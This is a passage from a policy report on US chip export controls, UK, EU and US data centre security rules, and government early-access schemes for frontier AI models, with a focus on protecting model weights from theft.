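In June 2025 Fortune (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report of a similar case, in which Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to build AI models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. No entry on the American control list covers the weights of such a model once it exists, so the chip rental is the last point at which the United States can easily intervene.

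The owner in Johor also has to worry about whether any earlier rentals to Chinese companies were lawful. Morrison Foerster describes the rule's statements on the legality of such rentals as "significant but contestable". An owner who relied on BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions has a good argument that the rentals were lawful, but may hesitate to make it to BIS, which decides on the owner's next shipment.

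### Bills on remote access and chip location

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, and the bill was still before Congress that June. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported that BIS relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 for the November rule. The rule avoids some of the legal difficulty by requiring a licence when chips are moved or their use changes, not when a customer logs in. The bill would still give controls on remote access a stronger legal basis if a data centre challenged them in court.

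The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, deals with smuggling. It would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location, and would require exporters to report chips found in the wrong place. Neither bill seems to have become law by December 2026.

A location check can time how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. The server sends a coded message that only that chip can answer. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets its answer within 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back. If someone had moved the chip to Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, the answer would take at least 17 milliseconds. A slow answer is weaker evidence of where the chip is, because network delays can also cause it.

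This would have helped the Singaporean authorities find the missing servers, but it would not expose the rental in Johor, because the chips there are where they should be and only the customer is elsewhere. Passing one of the two bills would therefore not remove the need for the other.

### Can BIS enforce it, and who bears the cost?

Bureaucracy Times criticises the rule for giving no country-by-country evidence of diversion and not making clear how BIS will measure success. The choice of countries looks uneven, since C4ADS traced shipments through India, which is not among the five. BIS may have evidence it cannot publish, but nobody outside the government can judge the list without that evidence.

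It is also unclear whether BIS can detect violations in practice. It inspected Megaspeed's site in late 2024, but two years later no clear finding is public. Rentals are harder to trace than shipments because they leave no customs records, and a Chinese company can rent through a front company whose owners are hard to identify. C4ADS had to piece together Megaspeed's ownership from corporate records and could say only that its ultimate owners "may have ties" to China.

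Supporters can answer that the rule puts much of the work on companies. Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including who indirectly owns them. A data centre has contracts, invoices and usage records for every large customer, and it risks losing access to American chips if it ignores those records. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) as an end to loopholes that China had exploited "for years".

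This answer is persuasive for large, established operators, which have a lot to lose, but much weaker for a company set up to evade the rules, which will produce whatever paperwork its suppliers want. Someone has to visit after the sale to catch such a company, which is why C4ADS calls for meaningful checks on end users and closer cooperation with governments in the region.

Partner governments already help enforce the controls. Malaysia's trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said in March 2025 that Washington had asked his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips it received (Fortune, 2025). Malaysia set up a task force to tighten its rules, but its companies now need licences, while American competitors in the same town are exempt. BIS can defend the exemption by arguing that American companies are easier to investigate and punish. However, the exemption also gives those companies a commercial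 advantage, and partner governments may doubt that cooperating benefits them.

American policy towards China itself is less strict than the rule might suggest. Conditions published in January in the Federal Register (2026) allow licensed sales of some advanced chips to China. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of the amount sold to American users, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment. The buyer must also screen its own customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. A Chinese company might therefore get a licence to own a chip in Shanghai while its subsidiary was still waiting for a licence to rent the same type of chip in Johor. The two policies are compatible if BIS applies similar standards to both, which its case-by-case review allows.

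### Britain, the EU and checks on who rents compute

Neither the UK nor any EU country is among the five, so the new country licences do not affect chips going to data centres in London or Paris. They still affect British and European companies that build elsewhere. For example, a British cloud company opening a site in Singapore needs a licence for its chips, while an American rival generally does not.

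The rental provision applies to data centres "wherever located". A data centre in Slough that rents 1,000 H100s to the London office of a Chinese developer exceeds the threshold and needs the US government's permission, even though the landlord, the building and the customer's staff are all in Britain. British law does not impose this requirement. The American rule applies because of the chips, and a British operator that ignored it would risk losing its future supply of them.

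Neither the UK nor the EU appears to have a general rule requiring data centres to find out who is behind a large order for compute. Both have sanctions laws that forbid business with listed people and companies, which requires some checking of customers. The EU went further in October 2025, when it restricted the supply of AI and high-performance computing services to Russia, but this restriction does not cover Chinese customers. The EU's AI Act regulates companies that put models on the European market, so it may not affect a developer that rents chips in Frankfurt to train a model for use only in China.

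US controls also have a domestic gap. BIS presents its rule as covering overseas data centres, and moving chips between American states is not an export. A Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia therefore seems to fall outside the rule. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report those that trained large AI models. The Biden administration left office without finalising the proposal.

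A British customer check could be much simpler than an export control. The government could require data centres to identify the ultimate owner of any customer that rents more than a set amount of compute, and to keep records that officials could inspect. Large operators already have to collect most of this information for the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Without such a rule, BIS may learn from a licence application that a Chinese developer is training a model in Britain, while the British government would find out only if the US government or the data centre told it.

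## Security rules for data centres

Data centre rules apply to a building and the company that runs it, regardless of which AI models are stored there. The EU has had such rules since October 2024. The UK's bill to introduce its own rules was in its last stages in Parliament in early December 2026. In January 2025, the United States wrote security terms for AI data centres on federal land, but it revoked them six months later. The EU rules and the UK bill are mostly about keeping services running, and neither sets a minimum standard for protecting model weights.

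### Critical national infrastructure

In September 2024 the UK government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure, its label for assets the country can't easily do without, such as the power grid and the water supply. According to Electrical Review's *Data centres join power grid in gaining Critical National Infrastructure designation* (2024), the designation gives operators a dedicated government team, priority access to the security services, and coordinated help in emergencies such as cyberattacks or extreme weather.

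The designation is an administrative decision rather than a law, so it does not require operators to do anything, including follow the government's advice. In March 2026, 18 months after the designation, *Data centres*, a UK government factsheet on the bill, said there were still "no minimum requirements for cyber security or operational resilience".

UK cloud providers, which rent out computing power over the internet, have had general security duties since the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations of 2018. A British company that rents out AI chips online therefore probably has a legal duty to secure its systems, but the landlord of the data centre that houses them has no such duty.

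The factsheet's main example of what can go wrong is an outage in July 2022, when two data centres serving a National Health Service trust failed in a heatwave. The outage disabled most clinical computer systems at three hospitals and cost the trust £1.4 million in unplanned technology spending. The government also worries about concentration in the industry, where ten operators earn 80% of the revenue and control two-thirds of the working capacity.

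### Which sites the UK bill would cover

The Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill would extend the 2018 regulations to data centres. The government introduced it in November 2025, and the Commons passed it in June 2026. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to return to the bill on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The bill will not become law until the two Houses agree on a text and it receives Royal Assent.

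The bill measures a data centre by its rated IT load, which is the power supplied to its computers in normal operation. It covers sites of 1 megawatt or more, but the threshold is 10 megawatts for an enterprise data centre, which its owner runs solely for its own needs. The law firm Gowling WLG notes that smaller server rooms and buildings not designed as data centres fall outside the definition.

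A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 kilowatts, so 1 megawatt can power roughly 800 chips. The American rule on renting compute to Chinese companies begins to apply at a similar number, about 760. Most commercial sites that host serious AI work will be well above that size.

The higher threshold would leave larger sites outside the bill's data centre rules. A developer with its own 9-megawatt site could run about 7,000 H100s there. At 40% of their top speed, the chips would perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, in about six weeks. The rules would not apply if the developer used the site only to train its own models.

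A data centre's power capacity is an even worse guide to whether it holds model weights. A 1,400-gigabyte model fits in the memory of 18 H100s, so three servers drawing 30 kilowatts could hold and run a complete copy. According to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026), Narayan, the AI minister, told the Commons committee on the bill that capacity was a proxy for how essential a site is. He added that the bill's rules on critical suppliers could cover a smaller data centre if essential services depended on it. This would help with a small site that serves hospitals, but not with a laboratory's private cluster, which may have no outside customers.

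Ministers will be able to change the thresholds as technology and risks change. They could in principle use this power to extend the rules to smaller AI sites.

### What operators would have to do

Operators above the threshold would have three main duties. They would have to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage risks to the systems their service relies on, take similar measures to prevent incidents and limit the damage, and report significant incidents. Ofcom, the communications regulator, would supervise them. It could demand information, inspect sites, interview staff, order interim security measures and impose fines.

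"Appropriate and proportionate" is about as vague as the "adequate" protection in the EU's AI Act, but the bill offers more ways to make it precise. A statutory code of practice will guide Ofcom's assessments, and ministers can set detailed duties in secondary legislation, which is quicker to pass than a new act. Operators will not have to comply with the duties until ministers have made some of that legislation.

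The wording also limits what operators must protect. The factsheet defines a data centre service as a physical structure with a hall for computers and supporting systems for electricity, cooling, security and backup. Operators must secure the network and information systems on which that service relies, including the software that controls the cooling and the door locks. These systems don't obviously include a tenant's own servers or the model on them, although an attacker who took over the door locks could reach both.

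The bill exempts services that the intelligence agencies provide and those that handle the government's secret or top-secret data. Ofcom would therefore not regulate an AI site built for classified work. The site would instead have to meet the government's internal security rules, which are presumably stricter.

The UK government has defended the narrow scope of its rules by saying "We regulate only where we must", as quoted by Westminster Brief. Singapore has chosen a stronger instrument, licensing. *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (Lee, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres will need a licence under the Digital Infrastructure Bill, which its parliament passed in October 2026. A regulator that issues licences can set conditions before a site opens, whereas a British operator will have three months after its designation to register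 with Ofcom.

### Ministerial directions

Part 4 of the bill lets ministers direct particular companies on national security grounds. When the government introduced the bill, it said ministers could, for example, order an organisation to increase its monitoring or isolate high-risk systems. In August 2026 it proposed rewording the summary of this power to refer to "particular circumstances involving a risk to national security interests", according to UK Parliament's *Running list of all amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). It also floated a ban on buying from risky vendors, according to Woollacott's *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (2026).

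This part of the bill could probably do the most to protect model weights. If the intelligence agencies learned that a foreign state had got into a data centre holding a frontier model, a minister could order the operator to cut off the affected systems. With a power over vendors, the government could also keep suspect equipment out of such a site beforehand. But a minister can issue a direction only if somebody notices the danger, and the most capable thieves are the least likely to be noticed.

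Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed going further. His amendment, reproduced in ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment*, would let ministers acquire "last-resort powers" to shut down a data centre, or an AI system in one, in an AI emergency. The amendment addresses models that are out of control. A shutdown would also stop a theft of model weights in progress, but it would not affect a copy that had already been stolen.

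The government tabled its own AI clause on 19 October. A week earlier, Narayan had said ministers were considering how to get near misses reported and how to make sure organisations learn from AI incidents. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment should help the government understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and stop them recurring, and secondary legislation will follow after consultation with industry. Smith, who reads the clause as a power over foreign developers, also objected that it arrived at the last stage at which Parliament could make substantial changes. That objection is fair whether or not Smith's reading is right, because the consultation will settle much of what the clause means in practice.

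### Who may buy a data centre

A hostile state could gain access to a data centre by buying it. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, the UK government can block acquisitions that threaten national security or attach conditions to them. Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Centres* that data infrastructure is one of 17 areas of the economy in which buyers must notify the government. Artificial intelligence is also one of the 17.

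The duty to notify generally applies when someone acquires more than 25% of a company's shares or votes, and a deal completed without the necessary approval is void. The 2021 regulations defined data infrastructure narrowly, based on operators that serve certain public bodies. In 2025 the government consulted on widening the definition to include data centres run by third parties more generally.

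The government can also call in deals for review when the parties did not have to report them. This power covers assets as well as companies, and the act's examples of assets include software, algorithms and trade secrets. Ministers could examine the sale of a building in Slough or, in principle, the sale or licensing of a model's weights to a foreign buyer. This gives the UK some control over lawful transfers of weights, which its export control lists do not, but the government would have to learn of the deal and find a risk to national security.

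Screening acquisitions can directly improve security when the government approves a deal on conditions, such as requiring the buyer to keep certain information from its parent company. It doesn't help when control of a site stays the same, because ministers have no deal to review even if a long-standing owner neglects the site's defences.

The United States has a similar power through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States. In the EU, each member state decides whether to block a deal, though the Commission can give an opinion.

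### AI Growth Zones and public supercomputers

The UK government has designated five AI Growth Zones, areas that can support data centres of more than 500 megawatts. *Data centres*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), describes the zones' benefits as faster connections to the electricity grid and lower energy bills. These benefits are not tied to any published standard for protecting models, although the government could have made good security a condition of entry.

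The same is true of the Data Centre Covenant, which the government published in October 2026 in response to local opposition. Developers that meet its "strict tests" can get quicker access to the grid. The tests that Clark and colleagues describe are about benefits to local communities, such as high environmental standards and investment in skills. The covenant is voluntary, but grid connections are so scarce that developers have a strong reason to comply. Adding a security test would therefore cost the government little and might achieve more than guidance alone.

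The UK has about 2 gigawatts of data centre capacity and expects to need around 6 by 2030, so most of the capacity it will have then does not exist yet. Some protections, such as thick walls between tenants or separate entrances for staff with access to sensitive machines, are much cheaper to include in a new building than to add later, and the opportunity to include them at the lower cost will pass as the new data centres are built.

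Public supercomputers raise a slightly different problem, because hundreds of outside researchers share them. Britain's largest public AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has more than 5,000 advanced chips and draws about 5 megawatts. Since it serves researchers from many institutions, it is probably not an enterprise data centre, so the 1-megawatt threshold would apply. UK Research and Innovation, the public body that funds much of this research, expects grant holders to check their partners and protect sensitive information. This helps guard against dishonest collaborators, but the government has not published a security level that a public supercomputer must meet before it can hold a frontier model's weights.

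### The EU's two directives

The EU's second Network and Information Security Directive (NIS2) has covered data centres and cloud providers since October 2024, though many member states were late to put it into national law. The UK's 2018 regulations implemented the first directive, and the law firm Clifford Chance (2025) describes the new British bill as similar to NIS2. The bill and NIS2 both extend the rules to more suppliers and strengthen enforcement.

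The UK and the EU measure size differently. The EU's NIS2 generally applies to companies with at least 50 employees or more than €10 million in turnover and assets, however much electricity they use. This test suits cloud companies better than data centres, which need few staff. NIS2 also excludes any data centre that a company owns and runs only for itself, with no equivalent of the UK's 10-megawatt threshold, above which such sites are covered. If the owner is covered for another reason, such as selling cloud services, it must still secure its own systems.

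NIS2 specifies security measures in more detail than the British bill. Article 21 lists ten kinds, including secure supply chains, encryption, access control, staff security and multi-factor login. A 2024 EU regulation adds detail for cloud and data centre providers, such as background checks for sensitive roles, special controls on administrators' accounts, separate network zones and barriers around the site. Many of these measures would slow down a thief. But each company decides how far to take them based on its own risks, and the regulation doesn't specify which attackers they must stop.

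The Critical Entities Resilience Directive deals with threats such as sabotage, natural disasters and terrorism. Member states had until July 2026 to identify organisations critical to their society or economy, which may include data centres. Those in most sectors must then assess their risks and protect their sites, and can ask for criminal record checks on staff in sensitive jobs.

The directive's main duties do not apply to data centres or other digital infrastructure, because EU lawmakers thought NIS2 already covered their physical security. If a government identifies a data centre as critical, however, it becomes subject to the strictest supervision under NIS2, whatever its size. The exemption avoids duplicate paperwork, but it also means that data centres cannot automatically use the directive's procedure for criminal record checks, even though their technicians may have physical access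 to weights worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Member states may fill this gap in national law.

The EU also plans AI gigafactories, publicly supported sites with around 100,000 advanced chips each. The programme behind them, EuroHPC, can exclude certain suppliers from its projects on security grounds. A separate proposal, the Cloud and AI Development Act, is not yet law. The Commission announced it in April 2025 with the aims of at least tripling the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years and running the most critical public uses on highly secure European cloud services. Both policies address dependence on foreign companies at least as much as theft, and European ownership alone does not make a site secure.

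### Federal land in the United States

The United States has no general federal law that sets security standards for private data centres. Executive Order 14141, which President Biden signed on 14 January 2025, tried to set some for companies that built on federal land. It told the Defense and Energy departments to each find at least three federal sites where companies could build very large AI data centres at their own expense.

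In return, the companies would have had to accept security conditions. Their applications had to explain how they would protect the site and the information stored there from physical and cyber threats, including how they would control which people and materials came in. They also had to be willing to work with the government on evaluating the national security risks of models developed at the sites. The order therefore covered both the building and the model, which neither the British bill nor NIS2 does. Its weakness was that it applied only to companies that wanted federal land, so a developer that disliked the terms could build on private land instead.

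President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025, before any company had built under it. The replacement, Executive Order 14318, aims to speed up permits for data centres and still offers federal land, but has no comparable set of security terms for AI models. The next day, the Energy Department chose four of its sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, for private AI data centres. The department could still write security conditions into individual leases.

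The administration's AI Action Plan, published on the same day as the revocation, took a narrower approach to data-centre security. It called for the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and the Commerce Department's standards institute to work with industry on new technical standards for high-security AI data centres. The plan said these sites had to resist the most determined and capable state attackers, which is roughly RAND's SL5. The sites were meant for military and intelligence work, so the standards would not automatically apply to the commercial data centres where companies train and run most frontier models.

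No such standard appears to be public as of December 2026, although the agencies may have written a classified one. The most detailed public draft, the SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues, is not binding. A public standard would be useful beyond the military, because companies that want to build to SL4 or SL5 could show it to their architects and suppliers, and other governments could cite it in their own rules.

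| Rule | Sites or companies covered | Security required | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK critical infrastructure designation | All data centres | None; government support only | In effect since September 2024 |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | 1 megawatt or more; 10 megawatts for an owner's private site | "Appropriate and proportionate" measures | Before Parliament |
| EU NIS2 Directive | Medium and large data centre and cloud companies | Ten kinds of measure, scaled to risk | In force; some member states late |
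| EU Critical Entities Resilience Directive | Organisations that member states identify as critical | Main duties do not apply to data centres | In force |
| US Executive Order 14141 | Private AI sites on federal land | Protection of the site and its information | Revoked July 2025 |
| US high-security standards | Military and intelligence AI sites | Defence against the most capable states | Planned; none public |

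### How a compliant data centre can lose a model

Suppose an AI developer rents a locked cage in a 20-megawatt data centre in Slough and keeps a 1,400-gigabyte frontier model there. The operator does everything the British bill would require. Guards check every visitor, generators take over if the power fails, and the network that controls the cooling is separate from the internet.

One of the developer's engineers, who has permission to read the weights, copies them to a server abroad in 19 minutes over the developer's own 10-gigabit line. The operator provides only space and electricity, so it can't read the encrypted traffic and has no reason to find a large transfer odd. No customer loses service. The operator has done nothing wrong, and the bill's data centre duties don't apply to the developer because it is only a tenant.

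A foreign intelligence service could also tamper with the developer's servers before delivery. The operator's checks on its own suppliers would not cover these machines, because the developer bought them. Or the service could recruit one of the operator's technicians to open the cage at night. The bill would help somewhat against this, since staff checks and a log of who opens each door are reasonable measures for any large site. But Ofcom would have to judge what is proportionate for a building where most tenants store emails and payroll records, and it could hardly require all of them to pay for SL5 defences.

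If the example were set in Frankfurt, NIS2 would require more specific measures from the operator, but the engineer would still have permission to read the weights and a network connection over which to send them. The main difference would come from the AI Act, which places a security duty on the developer. The UK is about to have a law for data centre operators but not one for developers.

One can argue that data centre law should stop here. The developer holds the encryption keys, decides who can read the weights and knows what they are worth, while the landlord may not know that the weights are in the building. Requiring the landlord to protect them would be unfair and might lead it to inspect its tenants' machines, which would create a new route for theft.

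The argument is sound for passwords, encryption and the vetting of engineers, but weaker for the building itself, because a tenant usually can't search people at the exit, rebuild the walls or vet the guards. RAND's higher security levels depend on measures like these. A large developer can get them through its contract or by leasing the whole site, but a smaller one has to take what the operator offers. When a cloud company owns the building, the servers and the network, its own administrators may be able to reach the weights unless confidential computing keeps them out.

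The UK could deal with part of this without another act. Ministers have the power to set detailed duties, and could probably use it to create a stricter category for sites that hold the weights of closed frontier models. These sites would need searches, separate zones and vetted staff. Tenants would first have to tell the operator or Ofcom that they kept such weights there. The resulting list of addresses would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service, so Ofcom would need to protect it about as carefully as the models.

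## Security terms in government purchasing and early access to models

Governments can also influence how developers protect their models without using regulation. A government that buys AI can make security a condition of the contract, and one that tests a model before release can agree with the developer on how to guard it during the test. In December 2025 the US Congress told the Defense Department to write security requirements for the AI it buys, but these do not appear to have reached contracts yet. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for early government access to the most capable models. The UK's AISI also relies on developers' consent to test models before release.

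### Section 1513 of the US defence law

Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 covers the AI and machine learning systems that the Defense Department acquires and their components, including source code, model weights, training data and the methods used to develop them. Unlike Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, it mentions weights directly. It is aimed at companies with contracts to develop, deploy, store or host these systems, so a cloud company that only hosts a model could also have to meet the requirements.

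The department must create a framework of cyber and physical security standards for these companies. The framework must cover security monitoring, insider threats, counterfeit parts and poisoned data from suppliers, tampering, and the theft or accidental exposure of AI systems. The law requires the department to give priority to the most capable systems, which attackers are likely to want most, but does not itself set a security level.

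Congress wanted the framework to build on the department's existing rules, such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a three-level scheme in which contractors show that they protect sensitive government information. The department can then write the new requirements into its procurement regulations and, through them, into individual contracts. Section 1513 itself only instructs the department, so suppliers are not bound until it does this.

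CMMC alone would not be enough to secure model weights, because it protects the government's information on a contractor's network, and the weights of a commercial model normally belong to the developer. A developer could be certified for the systems that hold military documents while keeping its weights on a separate cluster that no assessor had examined.

Section 1512 requires a department-wide security policy for the department's own use of AI. The policy must address threats such as tampering, data leaks, attacks through suppliers, and model extraction, in which an outsider reconstructs a model from its answers. If the department keeps a copy of a model on its own servers, section 1512 covers how officials guard that copy, and section 1513 covers what the supplier must do.

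The policy under section 1512 and a progress report to Congress on section 1513 were due by mid-June 2026. As of December, no contract clause based on section 1513 appears to be in force. In July the department suspended part of CMMC, the scheme that Congress expected the new framework to build on. The suspension left section 1513 in place, and the department can still put security terms in contracts, but the basis for the new framework is now less settled.

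### How much influence a buyer has

Purchasing terms bind only companies that want the contract. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A contract of that size is enough to make a company improve its access controls or hire more security staff. But IFP put the cost of full-scale SL5 facilities in the tens of billions of dollars, and even the full $200 million would cover only 1% of a $20 billion programme.

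Contracts also can't improve a leading developer's security if the government refuses to buy from that developer. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning US think tank, reports in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February 2026. The administration was trying to have the company designated a "supply chain risk".

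How well the framework protects a model's weights will depend largely on which copies it covers. A developer might install one copy in a government facility and run others for its commercial customers. If the contract protected only the government's copy, a thief could take an identical file from the commercial cluster. Section 1513 covers the components of any system the department acquires. That arguably includes the weights wherever the developer keeps them, but the department will have to make this explicit.

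The UK does not appear to have an equivalent of section 1513. It requires suppliers for some government contracts to hold Cyber Essentials, a certificate for basic measures such as firewalls and prompt software updates, and it sets stricter requirements for riskier defence contracts. These rules were not designed to protect model weights. The UK could add contract terms for that purpose without new legislation, but it is a smaller customer than the US and would have less bargaining power with an American developer.

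### Early access under Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Section 3 of the order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to set up a scheme that works as follows:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the development of classified tests of what AI models can do in cyber operations. The results determine the threshold for a "covered frontier model".
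2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on meets the threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The aim is to let organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defences early.

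The 30 days end when the partners receive the model, which may be some time before the public does. If a developer gave the government access on 1 March and the partners access on 31 March, the order would not set a date for the general release.

The EU and the American states use training compute to decide which models their rules cover. The order uses measured ability, which is closer to what the government is worried about and does not need updating each time training becomes more efficient. But a developer can check a model's training compute in its own records, while it has to ask the NSA whether the model has passed a secret test. The test also covers only cyber capabilities, so it could miss a model that was unusually good at biology but mediocre at hacking.

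The order says that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models, so a developer can decline to take part without breaking the order.

Several American agencies already had some early access. The Commerce Department's standards institute signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined them, and that the two older agreements had new terms. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, some officials thought the order gave another group work that the institute's testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was already doing.

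The NSA has broad ambitions for the new scheme. The agency's deputy director would not say which companies were participating, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in August in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

### What the security terms protect

The order makes access subject to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection". This condition applies only to models that a developer shares with the government, and it mainly protects the developer against leaks by officials. It does not require developers to secure their weights.

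If a developer gives the NSA access to a new model, the terms might limit which officials can use it and require a record of each session. If one of the developer's own engineers copied the weights in San Francisco, that would not break the order's terms on government access. Those terms also would not apply to a developer that stayed out of the scheme or never planned to release its model.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warns that concentrating sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers. This risk is smaller if officials use a model through an interface on the developer's servers than if they receive its weights.

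National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, signed three days after the order, comes closer to protecting weights held by developers. It directs the Defense and Energy departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI technologies. The Congressional Research Service suggests that this could include sharing information, joint testing and technical support. RAND thought in 2024 that companies would need this sort of help to reach SL5. The memorandum does not require companies to reach any particular security level.

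### The unpublished framework of August 2026

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Officials went through it privately with companies the next day. The White House did not intend to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The order classifies only the tests and threshold, but it does not require the framework to be published. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official defended the decision not to publish by saying that unclassified information is not necessarily something "we are going to broadcast".

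Most public information about the framework comes from people who attended the meetings or heard about them. According to the fullest account, Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Models under review would stay in high-security environments, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several agencies would take part in the review.

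Access logs and limits on staff are sensible measures, and RAND recommends both. But no figures are public, so outsiders can't tell whether "high-security" means something like SL2 or SL4. It is also unclear from the account whether the government would hold its own copy of the weights or use an isolated system controlled by the developer.

Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. This makes the tests more realistic, and fewer experimental versions leave the developer. But the government may not see a powerful model during the months when the company is using it internally, which is when it is most worth stealing.

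### Open-weight models

The framework does not cover open-weight models and explicitly places no restrictions on them after release. The storage rules would make little sense for a model that anyone can download. Early testing could still be useful because it would show what attackers were about to receive and give defenders a few weeks to prepare.

Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, reported that officials told companies they were considering extending the framework to open models. The extension would probably work better for American developers than for Chinese ones. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, said the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for models such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The framework relies on companies wanting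 good relations with the US government, and Moonshot AI has little reason to want them.

Smaller American developers complain instead about the secrecy, as Nolan (2026) describes in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. A company outside the meetings can't design its next model, or its security, to meet conditions it hasn't seen.

### Is the scheme voluntary?

The Center for American Progress argues that it is not. It points out that ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's two best models offline. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news", because the company had planned to open the model to everyone. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July. The think tank argues that these steps together amount to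 licensing, though it concedes that no single one does.

The White House rejects this. An official quoted in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* said that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases". The same article reports that developers' lists of trusted partners will need explicit government approval. That practice looks stricter than the order, which says only that the government and developers will "collaborate" on choosing partners.

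A source told Axios, in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release of its next model since before the action against Anthropic. Fear of similar treatment therefore can't explain all of its cooperation. But Altman told staff that a limited release was "not our preferred long term model".

The ban on reading section 3 as a licensing scheme also leaves the dispute unsettled, because it only limits what officials can do under that section. The letters to Anthropic relied on export law, which the order does not change. A developer can lawfully refuse an early test and then receive a letter that stops it from serving foreign customers. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, similarly treats the export directive as a direct expression of the control that the order had only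 hinted at.

The scheme is legally voluntary, but a large developer that refused would risk serious commercial harm. The government could use this influence to demand better protection of weights, but so far it seems to have used it to decide when companies release models and to whom.

The administration has since asked for more. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Ten days later, a White House task force said that companies must report and fix security incidents involving their models. It called this a national security obligation but specified no penalties or means of enforcement (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). To punish a company that failed to report an incident, officials would probably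 have to use export controls or contracts again.

The White House's AI task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to answer questions about how the government should handle AI. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the task force commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers. One of the report's three subjects is "model control and accountability", which could include protecting weights.

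### AISI's agreements with developers

The UK gets early access to models through agreements with each developer. In 2025 the government signed public memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and, at the end of the year, Google DeepMind. The memoranda are statements of intent and are not legally binding. Their security provisions mostly cover studying the risks that models pose and sharing technical information with AISI, and do not set a standard for protecting the developer's weights. AISI and a company can agree separately on confidentiality and handling for a particular test.

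AISI can do most of its work without a copy of the weights. Its testing software, Inspect, can send tasks to a model through the developer's interface and record the answers. A developer can turn off some safeguards for AISI's account, so that testers can see what the model can do, while keeping the weights on its own servers. Public accounts of AISI's tests of closed models generally describe access to a running model, so this is probably the usual arrangement, though individual agreements may differ. AISI can download open-weight models like anyone else.

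If AISI had the weights, its researchers could also examine the model's internal calculations, retrain it to see how easily its safeguards can be removed, and be certain that the developer had not changed it during a test. Developers can offer some of this through special interfaces, but AISI then has to trust that the interface connects to the right model.

Testing a model through an interface carries less risk of theft than holding its weights. Someone who broke into AISI would find sensitive prompts, results and perhaps login details, but not a frontier model. If AISI held weights, it would need defences as strong as those of the developer that supplied them.

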